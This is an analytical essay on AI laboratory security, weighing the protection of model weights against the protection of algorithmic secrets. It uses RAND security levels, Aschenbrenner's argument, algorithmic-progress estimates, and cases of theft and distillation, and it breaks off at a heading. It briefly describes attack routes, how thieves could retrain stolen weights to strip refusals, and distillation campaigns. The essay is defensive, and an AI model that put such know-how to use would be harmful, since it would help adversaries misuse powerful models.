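# Protecting Model Weights and Protecting Algorithmic Secrets: How the Balance Shifts Near Transformative AI

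## What can be stolen from an AI laboratory, and the claim that its value changes

A company that builds advanced artificial intelligence holds two kinds of asset that a thief can copy. Model weights are the large file of numbers that makes up a finished AI model, and anyone who loads them onto enough suitable chips can use the model's full capabilities. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods the company used to make that model and hopes to use to make better ones. Both are information, so the owner still has them after a theft and may never learn that it happened.

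People who work on AI security disagree about whether to protect model weights or algorithmic secrets first. A common view is that the answer changes as AI improves. On this view, secrets matter more while computing power is scarce and each new model soon falls behind its successors, and weights matter more once a model can directly give its owner a large military or economic advantage, or can do AI research itself. The dispute is as much about timing as about value, because some defences take years to build, and a laboratory that waits until its weights are valuable may be unable to protect them in time.

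### Weights, compute and secrets

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps (its architecture) with an enormous number of adjustable values. Training repeatedly adjusts these values to improve the model's predictions on vast quantities of text. The final values are the weights. Compute is the processing power needed to train the model and, in much smaller amounts, to run it each time someone uses it (inference).

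A thief would want the file of model weights because training a model costs far more than running it, and someone who steals the weights pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, and four tokens make about three words). At that price, GPT-4's training cost would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of use. These figures are more than two years old, and both costs have changed since.

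Algorithmic secrets are harder to define than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the report on weights, calls them "algorithmic insights" and defines these as any new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Some apply before or during training, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning data, or a rule that predicts how ability grows with compute. Others are applied after training to turn a raw model into a useful one at low cost. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run, or get better answers from it without changing the weights. The definition covers both ideas and working code, but excludes raw datasets, weights and general knowledge that is already public.

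A laboratory can thus improve its models by spending more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the compute it has. Effective compute puts the two on one scale. The usual definition, which appears in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is:

effective compute = training compute × compute-efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a laboratory trains its models with 10^26 arithmetic operations, then finds a method that reaches the same ability with a third as many. Its next run of 10^26 operations will match what the old method would have produced with 3 × 10^26, so its effective compute has tripled without buying more chips. Researchers count such gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three (the square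 root of ten is 3.16).

The scale makes it possible to compare a stolen method with a shipment of chips. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, using wording from Epoch researchers, defines the measure as the increase in scale that would have matched the new performance "absent innovation". This assumes that some increase would have been enough. If the old method could never have reached that performance on any number of chips, the new method's value can't be expressed as an amount of compute.

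In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), then running the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined the remaining term, transformative AI, roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test that an AI system could pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the jobs that accounted for most full-time employment, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, for about what the human workers cost. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, for example in surveillance or autonomous weapons. He meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, since a system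 that beat people in only a few fields might be enough.

This definition depends on a model's consequences, which appear only after the model exists, but a laboratory has to decide how to protect the model before seeing them. Arguments about security therefore focus on two abilities that a laboratory can hope to measure beforehand. Decisive capability is the power to give whoever holds the model a large strategic advantage without further research. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI research goes with the model's help than without it.

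### What each theft gives the thief

Weights are, at least in principle, easy to keep in one place. RAND put the size of a leading model in 2024 in the terabytes, and copying a file that large is slow and easy to notice. Customers and most staff only need to send the model questions and get answers, so a laboratory can give them access through software that never releases the weights. In practice, however, some weights still sat on researchers' own machines and laptops, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. A model in commercial use also exists in many copies, since the laboratory trains it, experiments on it, uses it internally, serves it to the public and sometimes installs it on a customer's premises.

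A training recipe can exist at the same time as code on an engineer's laptop, an internal document, a slide in a presentation to executives and something a dozen people remember. At a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security specialists said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how hard it is to steal. Of the 44 routes of attack they list, 38 come from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones exist mostly because people can talk and be watched. For example, an attacker could read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw an engineer out in conversation or approach a former employee.

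Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that stealing a leading model's weights meant moving about two terabytes, while stealing a useful share of a month's best secrets meant moving about one kilobyte, or a longish paragraph of plain text. Dean calls this a millionfold difference, but the ratio of those figures is two billion. He also estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company had fairly broad access to its secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. Secrets can also spread without theft because, as Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, people change employers all the time and take secrets with them.

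Weights and algorithmic secrets differ just as sharply in what a thief can do with them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without a research programme. They need chips for inference and the architecture, which RAND thought they might infer from the structure of the weights. They can also lightly retrain the model to remove its refusals to help with, say, weapons, and nobody at the laboratory will be monitoring what they ask it. The laboratory cannot take the file back, and in 2024 RAND counted at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked.

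A stolen method, unlike stolen weights, is not a model the thief can run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the gain as "generative" because the thief can build the method into one model after another and adapt it to their own hardware. The thief therefore gains the capacity to build advanced AI, rather than the single instance of it that a weight thief gets. This applies only to thieves who have chips, data and skilled engineers. Anyone else can at best sell the method to a better-equipped buyer or use it to close some narrow gap. A method that fits in a kilobyte may be worth billions of dollars to a well-funded rival laboratory and nothing to a terrorist group, while both could use a dangerous set of weights.

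The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model is then trained further to give answers that the second scores highly. The method did much to turn raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what an adversary would have gained by obtaining the core technique before it was published. The adversary would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards far more usable, and the advantage would have compounded with each generation.

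The example supports the point about complementary resources more strongly than the report spells out. The publication it cites dates from 2017, when the researchers were applying RLHF to video games and simulated robots. OpenAI's instruction-following language models, which made RLHF famous, came out in 2022. Someone who stole the method in 2016 would have had no large language model to use it on, though it later became very valuable. So a secret can gain value after it is stolen, once the technology it improves exists. A secret can also lose value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that its shelf life ends when a better technique replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently, which can take anywhere from weeks to years.

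The two assets overlap a little. Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal little about a laboratory's research beyond the model's architecture. The exception is a model trained on the company's internal documents, because a thief could query it for that information. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already. A rival can also get some of the same value without the weights or the secrets through distillation, a legally grey method in which it trains its own model on the answers of the laboratory's public one.

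### Five classes of attacker and two scales of defence

The protection a laboratory needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind them, and gives each class a matching security level for weights, now called weight security levels 1 to 5 (WSL1 to WSL5). The 2026 report keeps the same classes and adds a parallel scale for secrets, insight security levels 1 to 5 (ISL1 to ISL5).

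| Level | Attack it should stop | Weights (WSL): typical measures | Secrets (ISL): typical additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur: one person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, encryption where practical | Intrusion detection on key devices |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic: one capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; every copy tracked | Sharing within teams on a need-to-know basis; exit procedures for leavers |
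| 3 | Criminal syndicate: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Access only through software that makes copying hard; insider-threat programme | Formal compartments with named members; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware that caps how fast data can leave | Separate encryption for each compartment; offline networks; travel rules |
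| 5 | Top-priority operation by the strongest states: 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of defence | Nobody in two top compartments; no remote work; living quarters on site |

The steps between classes are uneven. RAND estimates that the most capable states can mount more than 100 attacks of the fourth class a year, while only a handful of operations belong to the fifth. The assurance is also weaker at the top security level. A laboratory at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop most attacks of its class, whereas at level 5 someone could only plausibly claim that it can. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve with the means then available.

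Both scales rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed far more about the bottom levels than the top. RAND interviewed 32 people for the weights scale. Some thought the WSL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation of the fifth class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based the secrets scale on a May 2025 workshop with 20 participants, mostly from security. Only one listed AI research as a specialism, which is a weak basis for a scale whose upper levels would reorganise how AI researchers work. The participants all agreed that insiders and human spying are the main danger to secrets. They also thought even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

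Dean offers a stricter, numerical version that a laboratory could in principle be shown to fail. A laboratory reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching attacker from taking its best model's weights within two months. It reaches a given level for secrets if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the same attacker from taking more than one kilobyte of the ten most valuable kilobytes that the past month's research produced. The one-month window is sensible because it measures whether a thief can keep up with the laboratory, so a single old leak counts for little.

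A laboratory can be at different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that aims for WSL4 but stays at ISL2 because it thinks its weights are the more likely target.

### Secrets now, weights later: Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known case for the opposite priority is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and thought that American laboratories were guarding the way to it no better than an ordinary start-up guards its software. The argument has five premises, the last of which is the practical conclusion:

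1. The weights of today's models soon lose their value to a thief.
2. Secrets multiply a rival's compute, in this training run and in later ones.
3. Some later model will be decisive in itself or will automate AI research.
4. A thief who took that model's weights could run it.
5. So secrets need the strongest protection first, and weights need it later.

Aschenbrenner spends the least effort on the claim that present weights matter little. He says in passing that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it "doesn't do that much for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). The reason has to come from the rest of the series. If methods and computing clusters both improve several-fold in a year, a rival will soon be able to train a better model than the one it stole.

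Aschenbrenner estimates that protecting its lead in methods could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute to the American side, and that China would gain as much by stealing those methods as from a cluster ten or more times larger. The range assumes that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth a factor of 10 and a four-year lead a factor of 100, provided that the laggard discovers nothing for itself in the meantime. Aschenbrenner also estimates that American export controls on advanced chips perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, which is equivalent to one year of the same trend. In Aschenbrenner's view, the United States was accepting large commercial losses to impose the controls while losing an equal advantage through leaks in conversation.

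Two further considerations raise the estimate. First, laboratories published most of their methods until a couple of years before the essay, so rivals worked from much the same ideas and the gap in methods stayed small. By 2024 the leaders had stopped publishing, and Aschenbrenner expected the gap to widen. Second, he believed that laboratories were about to run out of text to train on, and that more compute would not improve models much after that. The most important secrets would then be the ways past this "data wall", such as learning by trial and error or training on text written by models. A rival without such a method could not catch up by buying more chips, so effective compute could not measure the gap. The estimate of 10 to 100 times would therefore be too low until the rival found its own method, and too high after that.

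The chapter's historical model is the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could serve in a reactor. Leo Szilard pressed for secrecy, and Fermi reluctantly withheld the result. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong, and had nothing to check it against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner calls this a decisive wrong path. The German effort was also small and short of money, so the measurement alone can't explain its failure. But the story does show that knowing which approaches fail is also a secret. A count of efficiency gains misses this kind of secret, which can be written down in one line.

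Aschenbrenner's evidence that secrets were escaping in 2024 consists mostly of anecdotes about talk at San Francisco parties, office windows that anyone could look through, and sensitive work done on easily hacked commercial software. The strongest evidence is a US indictment of a Google engineer. According to the prosecutors, the engineer pasted confidential code into the Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a private account, which helped the copying escape immediate detection. Aschenbrenner predicted that the key breakthroughs for AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. Aschenbrenner still thought secrets could be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the working details of a given breakthrough, and quantitative trading firms keep their edge even though an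 hour's conversation could give it away.

Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights just before an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. A country that had been far behind could immediately use the stolen model for AI research and start an explosion of its own. The theft would also make safety harder by shortening the leading country's lead. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave time to make such systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a race in which each side skipped its precautions.

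This argument depends heavily on the claim that a thief could run the model, which Aschenbrenner mostly takes for granted. At half a cent per thousand tokens, one copy is cheap to run, but automating a research programme takes a great many copies working day and night, as well as chips for the experiments they design. Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that China can build on a vast scale, since the chapter argues that it may outbuild the United States in large clusters. But that is in tension with the case for protecting algorithmic secrets, which depends on the rival being short of compute. The fewer chips a rival has, the more a method that saves chips is worth to it, and the less research it can do with a stolen model.

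### What is worth more, and what must start

"Secrets first, weights later" can mean that a thief would gain more today from stealing secrets than weights, or that work on protecting secrets has to begin today while work on protecting weights can wait. The premises about ageing models, multiplied compute and a later decisive model bear on how much a theft is worth at different times. They don't cover how long a defence takes to build, so they aren't enough to determine when the work on it has to begin.

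Aschenbrenner's dates show that work to protect weights may have to begin years before the weights are worth stealing. The June 2024 essay treated AGI in three to four years, between mid-2027 and mid-2028, as a real possibility. It also held that state-proof protection for weights probably takes many years to develop because it needs new hardware and redesigned data centres. If "many" means four, that work had to begin between mid-2023 and mid-2024, when, by Aschenbrenner's account, existing weights were hardly worth stealing. Aschenbrenner sees this and calls for a crash programme on weights to begin immediately, which readers who remember only the slogan would put off.

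There is no such interval for secrets. A method that leaks in 2024 can go into the model that a rival trains in 2027, so protection has to work from the day the method is discovered. Even someone who cares only about the eventual decisive model therefore has a reason to guard secrets early. A copy of GPT-4's weights would do little to help a rival build that model, but techniques that laboratories invented while GPT-4 was current might be part of it. This reason is stronger the longer secrets keep their value, and there is little reason to guard a technique early if everyone will rediscover it within a few months.

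RAND's scales also make the slogan hard to take literally. Each insight level (ISL) includes the measures of the corresponding weight level (WSL) and adds more, because a laboratory cannot keep its methods safe on vulnerable systems. A company can therefore be at WSL4 and ISL2, as in the example that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give, but on these definitions it cannot be at ISL4 and WSL2. A company that gives its secrets the strongest protection first must also do most of the work of protecting weights, apart from any measures that guard only the weight file.

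The laboratories seem to have started by protecting weights rather than algorithmic secrets. In 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat for its article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that thinking about protecting "that one file" took up almost half of his job. Aschenbrenner's argument implies that this was a mistake if all that matters is what a thief would have gained that year, but 2023 was a reasonable time to start if learning to protect the file takes most of a decade.

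## Why secrets are worth more while models age quickly

Aschenbrenner argued that secrets should be guarded first because a stolen model soon goes out of date, while a stolen method multiplies a rival's effective compute in every run that uses it. Both claims depend on how fast methods improve. If they improved slowly, a stolen model would stay near the frontier for years, and a year's worth of secrets would help a rival very little.

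### How fast methods improve

Language models predict text better as they grow and train on more of it, following a regular pattern called a scaling law. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used this pattern to separate the gains from better methods from the gains from more compute. They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard test passages and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of training data counts for more every year. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.5 to 14 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year and credits a 2024 study, so its range is probably this same interval,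 not a separate estimate.

These results cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Ho and colleagues left out everything laboratories do to a model afterwards, including the kind of training that produced the reasoning models of late 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares training compute with a combined measure of ability across many tests, which should capture those later gains. Its central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, or 9 among the models with the best methods of their time. But its estimates for three families of models range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50, so the figure of 6 is no more reliable than the pre-training estimate of 3.

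Prices are easier to observe than training compute, which companies rarely disclose. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of thinner profit margins and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of margins, they looked only at open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), which sell at close to cost because many companies host them. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, they divided the fall in cost by the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining fall, a factor of about 3 a year, to better methods.

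Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has a much higher figure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on each of five tests fell 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

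The two figures are compatible because 13 is the factor a buyer saves and 3 is the factor saved through better methods. If methods contributed a factor of 3 and hardware a factor of 1.3 over Epoch's period too, together they would explain a factor of about 4, leaving a factor of about 3 for competition and everything else. Prices also fall faster for recently reached levels of performance. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern, with a 31-fold annual fall for the highest band of science scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. An average that includes many recently reached levels will therefore be high.

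Other methods give much lower estimates. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted posted prices for model quality and found that they fell by only about a factor of 2 a year. Excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed that estimate by two thirds. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

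The value of a stolen method depends on how much compute it saves, and the evidence on that is more consistent than the headlines suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the pre-training history with the price trend after removing the effect of hardware, and finds that they roughly agree. A factor of 3 a year is a fair working number. The 13-fold figure is relevant to how quickly the market undercuts someone who stole a model to sell its abilities or to avoid paying for them.

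### What a thief gains in the next training run

Suppose the leading laboratory has 100 units of compute and a rival has 20. The leader finds a method that reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, which is about a year's progress at the measured rate. Its next run is then equivalent to using 300 units with the old method.

| What the rival steals | Best model it can use at once | Effective compute of its next run | Leader's advantage in that run |
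|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Its own | 20 | 15 times |
| The leader's new model | The leader's | 20 | 15 times |
| The leader's method | Its own | 60 | 5 times |

Stealing the method cuts the leader's advantage from 15 times to 5 times, the ratio of their chips. Stealing the model gives the rival a much better model to use today, but the rival still trains its next one with 20 units.

Growth rates let us convert these ratios into months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 5 times a year. Combined with a yearly factor of 3 from better methods, this means effective compute at the frontier grows about 15 times a year. If the rival's grows at the same pace, an advantage of 15 times is a lead of one year and an advantage of 5 times is a lead of seven months. Stealing the method therefore brings the rival five months closer,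 while stealing the model saves it the year it would have needed to build an equal one. The model is worth more on the day of the theft, but it loses value as the rival's own runs catch up with it. The method keeps saving compute until the rival would have found it anyway or something better replaces it, so secrets are worth more overall only if that takes long enough.

The factor of three also assumes that a method saves the same share of compute for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without well-known improvements. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most of the smaller improvements saved the same share at every scale, but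 changes whose savings grow with scale seem to account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. A method that triples the leader's effective compute might therefore only double the rival's, raising it to 40 units instead of 60.

The savings from stolen methods don't fully multiply either. In the same experiments, multiplying the savings from each improvement on its own gives a factor of 21.7, but all of them together saved a factor of only 7.9. Aschenbrenner's estimate that secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute assumes that several years of gains compound in full. The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the exact ratios may not hold at a leading laboratory. Still, both effects make a bundle of secrets worth less to a small rival than simple arithmetic implies.

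The table also undervalues weights. It assumes that a stolen model does nothing for the next training run, but the thief can use it as a teacher. They can generate as many training examples as their chips allow, without an account that the laboratory could ban, and can read the model's full reasoning even where the laboratory hides it from customers. The 20 in the table is too low for a thief who knows how to do this, though it is hard to say by how much.

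Real rivals can be further behind in hardware than this imaginary one. In a November 2026 entry in its publications list, *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. This compares two sites, not two countries. But if a laboratory had 7 units of computing capacity to the leader's 100, the stolen method would raise it only to the equivalent of 21. The leader would still have nearly five times as much, even if it never used the method.

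### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Anyone can download an AI model for free, so the value of stealing the best closed model depends on how far behind the free ones are. Raschka (2026) measures this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Several earlier flagship open-weight models trailed by two to six months at release.

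Other measurements make the gap longer. Epoch AI's own index shows an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, a gap of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, knowingly or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. A thief who copied the best public model on its release day would thus have had a better model than the free alternatives for between three and ten months.

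That is short compared with the time a serious theft takes. RAND's fourth class of attack, an ordinary operation by a leading state agency, can last a year. A model that was the best in the world when such an operation began would probably be worse than a model anyone could download for free when it ended. But the spies would want a way into the company, and would take whatever model was newest when they got there. If they stayed undetected, they could keep taking new models, so they would have little reason to care how fast each one aged. The first premise is sound for a single theft but much weaker for a lasting intrusion.

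The gap is also measured from a model's release, so it leaves out the extra months gained by someone who steals the model before then. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Ageing lowers a model's value only to people who want to be ahead of others. A model that could help a criminal with a dangerous task on the day of the theft can still do so after better models have appeared.

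### Reasoning models as a test of secrecy

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the key breakthroughs for AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He expected the most valuable secrets to be ways of improving models without more human text, such as learning by trial and error. OpenAI produced a breakthrough of this kind three months later, which makes it a good test of his prediction.

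On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the approaches that succeed more likely. It did not publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a paper explaining its method. R1 came 130 days after the o1 preview, which matches the lag that Raschka gives.

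A leak could explain this, but nobody has published evidence of one. Distillation is a likelier contributor. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that month that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on output from OpenAI's models. But distillation can't fully explain it, because DeepSeek's paper describes a version called R1-Zero that learned to reason without worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek rewarded it for using the right format and for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and it began to produce long chains of reasoning. Outside researchers soon got the same effect in small models on simple number puzzles, so the method didn't depend on anything DeepSeek may have taken from OpenAI.

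Independent discovery fits the dates best. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematical reasoning that described the learning algorithm it later used for R1. Moonshot AI described a similar approach within days of R1. Both Chinese companies were evidently pursuing the same method, and o1 must have helped them by proving that it worked. In Aschenbrenner's story of the German graphite measurement, a rival gave up on a method that worked, and the launch of o1 made it unlikely that anyone would make the same mistake with reinforcement learning.

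On the public evidence, Aschenbrenner's forecast has not come true as worded, but what he feared happened sooner than he expected. A Chinese laboratory had the method seven months after his essay, five months before the period in which he predicted leaks. Better security at OpenAI would probably not have prevented this.

The case also shows that a secret can be stolen earlier than the model built on it. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics, as a possible breakthrough. If Q* was an ancestor of o1, as later reporting suggested, OpenAI had about 14 months before its rivals caught up, and someone who stole the method at the start of that period would have gained far more than 130 days. The weights of o1 could not have been stolen until the model existed. Methods need the strongest protection between their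 discovery and the launch of the first model that uses them, but companies can easily neglect security in this period because they have nothing to show yet.

Aschenbrenner thought that rivals would fall further behind once the leaders stopped publishing. They did, but not by enough to support the largest claims about the value of secrets. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the gap between open-weight and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. But at Aschenbrenner's own rate of progress, a lead in methods would have to be two to four years long to be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. A four-month lead is worth about 1.4 times more compute if methods improve threefold each year, and about 2 times more if they improve ninefold.

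The larger estimate could still be right. The gap may be small because secrets leak so freely, in which case it reflects poor security rather than how little there is to protect. The public record can't settle this, because outsiders can't tell a successful leak from an independent discovery.

### The record of known thefts

At the end of 2025, there was no public record of an outside attacker, such as a spy service or a rival laboratory, stealing a leading closed model's weights, though the leak that RAND counted in 2024 shows that weights can get out.

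Several thefts of secrets are known, and the best documented is the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom Aschenbrenner cited. US prosecutors charged Ding in 2024 with taking files on Google's AI chips and on the software that joins thousands of them into a single machine, while working with companies in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The files would help somebody build a training cluster, but they didn't describe how to train a model, so even this case isn't quite the kind of theft the argument is about.

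In October 2026 an OpenAI engineer was arrested on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, TechSpot reported. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reached its weights. Protecting only the weight file would not prevent this kind of recording. The same month, a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, said that no weights or source code were exposed, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. However, engineers also discuss what worked in internal messages, and a single paragraph may be enough to describe a method.

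These cases do not establish that secrets are being stolen and weights are not. They are few, and none shows a training method reaching a competitor. Known thefts are also a biased sample, because moving terabytes of weights leaves traces that a company can look for, while an engineer who changes jobs with a good idea leaves none. The lack of known weight thefts is therefore weak evidence that weights are safe, and the number of known thefts of secrets is almost no guide to how many have occurred.

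### Distillation and rediscovery

Guarding secrets may seem pointless if a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it questions, a technique called distillation, and can rediscover a hidden method within months. The best evidence for this objection came on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The news site MeriTalk reports that the agencies accuse the companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's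 Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes them as describing distillation as the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

Billions of tokens cost little compared with training a model. At the half a cent per thousand that RAND cited in 2024, a billion tokens cost $5,000, and the bill would still be trivial at ten times that price. That is far too little text to replace pre-training, which now uses trillions of data points, but it can teach an existing model to reason, write code and act as an agent. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists these abilities as the attackers' targets.

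Epoch AI's figures suggest that some such help is involved. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about an eleventh of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, released nearly six months earlier, and the two score almost the same on its index. Over that time, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 if they improved 3 times a year, or 2.8 if they improved 9 times a year. The remaining factor of at least 4 could come from distillation, published research or a particularly good team. It could also come from an error, since Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

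Distillation, however, copies what a model does, not how its makers built it. A rival can't query a model to learn a cheaper way to pre-train, or to find out which research directions the laboratory tried and dropped. Distillation also works only on models the rival can query, which excludes those a laboratory keeps for itself. It can bring a follower close to the best released model but can't help the follower overtake it. The longer gap on private tests suggests that even the copied abilities are narrower than they look.

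Laboratories can respond to distillation after it begins, for example by closing accounts and hiding a model's reasoning, but they can't recall a leaked method. These measures may not help much. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories, and the September warning described campaigns on an industrial scale.

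Distillation reduces the value of stolen weights more than the value of stolen methods. Someone who steals an ordinary released model mostly gains its abilities, and a rival can already get many of those by distilling the model through a customer account. There is no similarly easy substitute for the methods behind the next model. While the best models are on sale to the public and no single one is decisive, this is a better argument for guarding secrets first than any estimate of how much they multiply compute.

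## When a model's abilities are decisive in themselves

Distillation works much less well on abilities that a laboratory withholds from its customers. Since June 2026 Anthropic has offered one underlying model in two forms (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has safeguards against misuse, but only approved organisations can use Claude Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards. A thief who took the weights would have the abilities of both.

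Aschenbrenner argues that weights might one day need the strongest protection, either because a model may be decisive in itself or because it may automate AI research. A model can be decisive without doing any research, so each possibility needs its own test.

### Three conditions

To be decisive, and so give a large strategic advantage without further research, an ability has to meet three conditions:

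1. **It works at once.** The thief can use it without first making a discovery or training another model.
2. **The thief has enough compute.** This means enough to run the model on the scale that the use requires, which may be far more than one copy.
3. **The advantage outlasts the reaction.** The thief gets what they want before the leading laboratory, its government or the intended victims can counter it.

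The condition about reaction requires *u*, the number of months the thief needs to put the model to use, to be smaller than *r*, the number of months everyone else needs to respond. A state that wants lasting superiority needs *r* to be very long, while a terrorist group that wants to do damage once only has to act before the response comes. Such an attack might give nobody a strategic advantage, but a laboratory still has to count the damage when deciding how well to guard its weights.

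### What Claude Mythos can do

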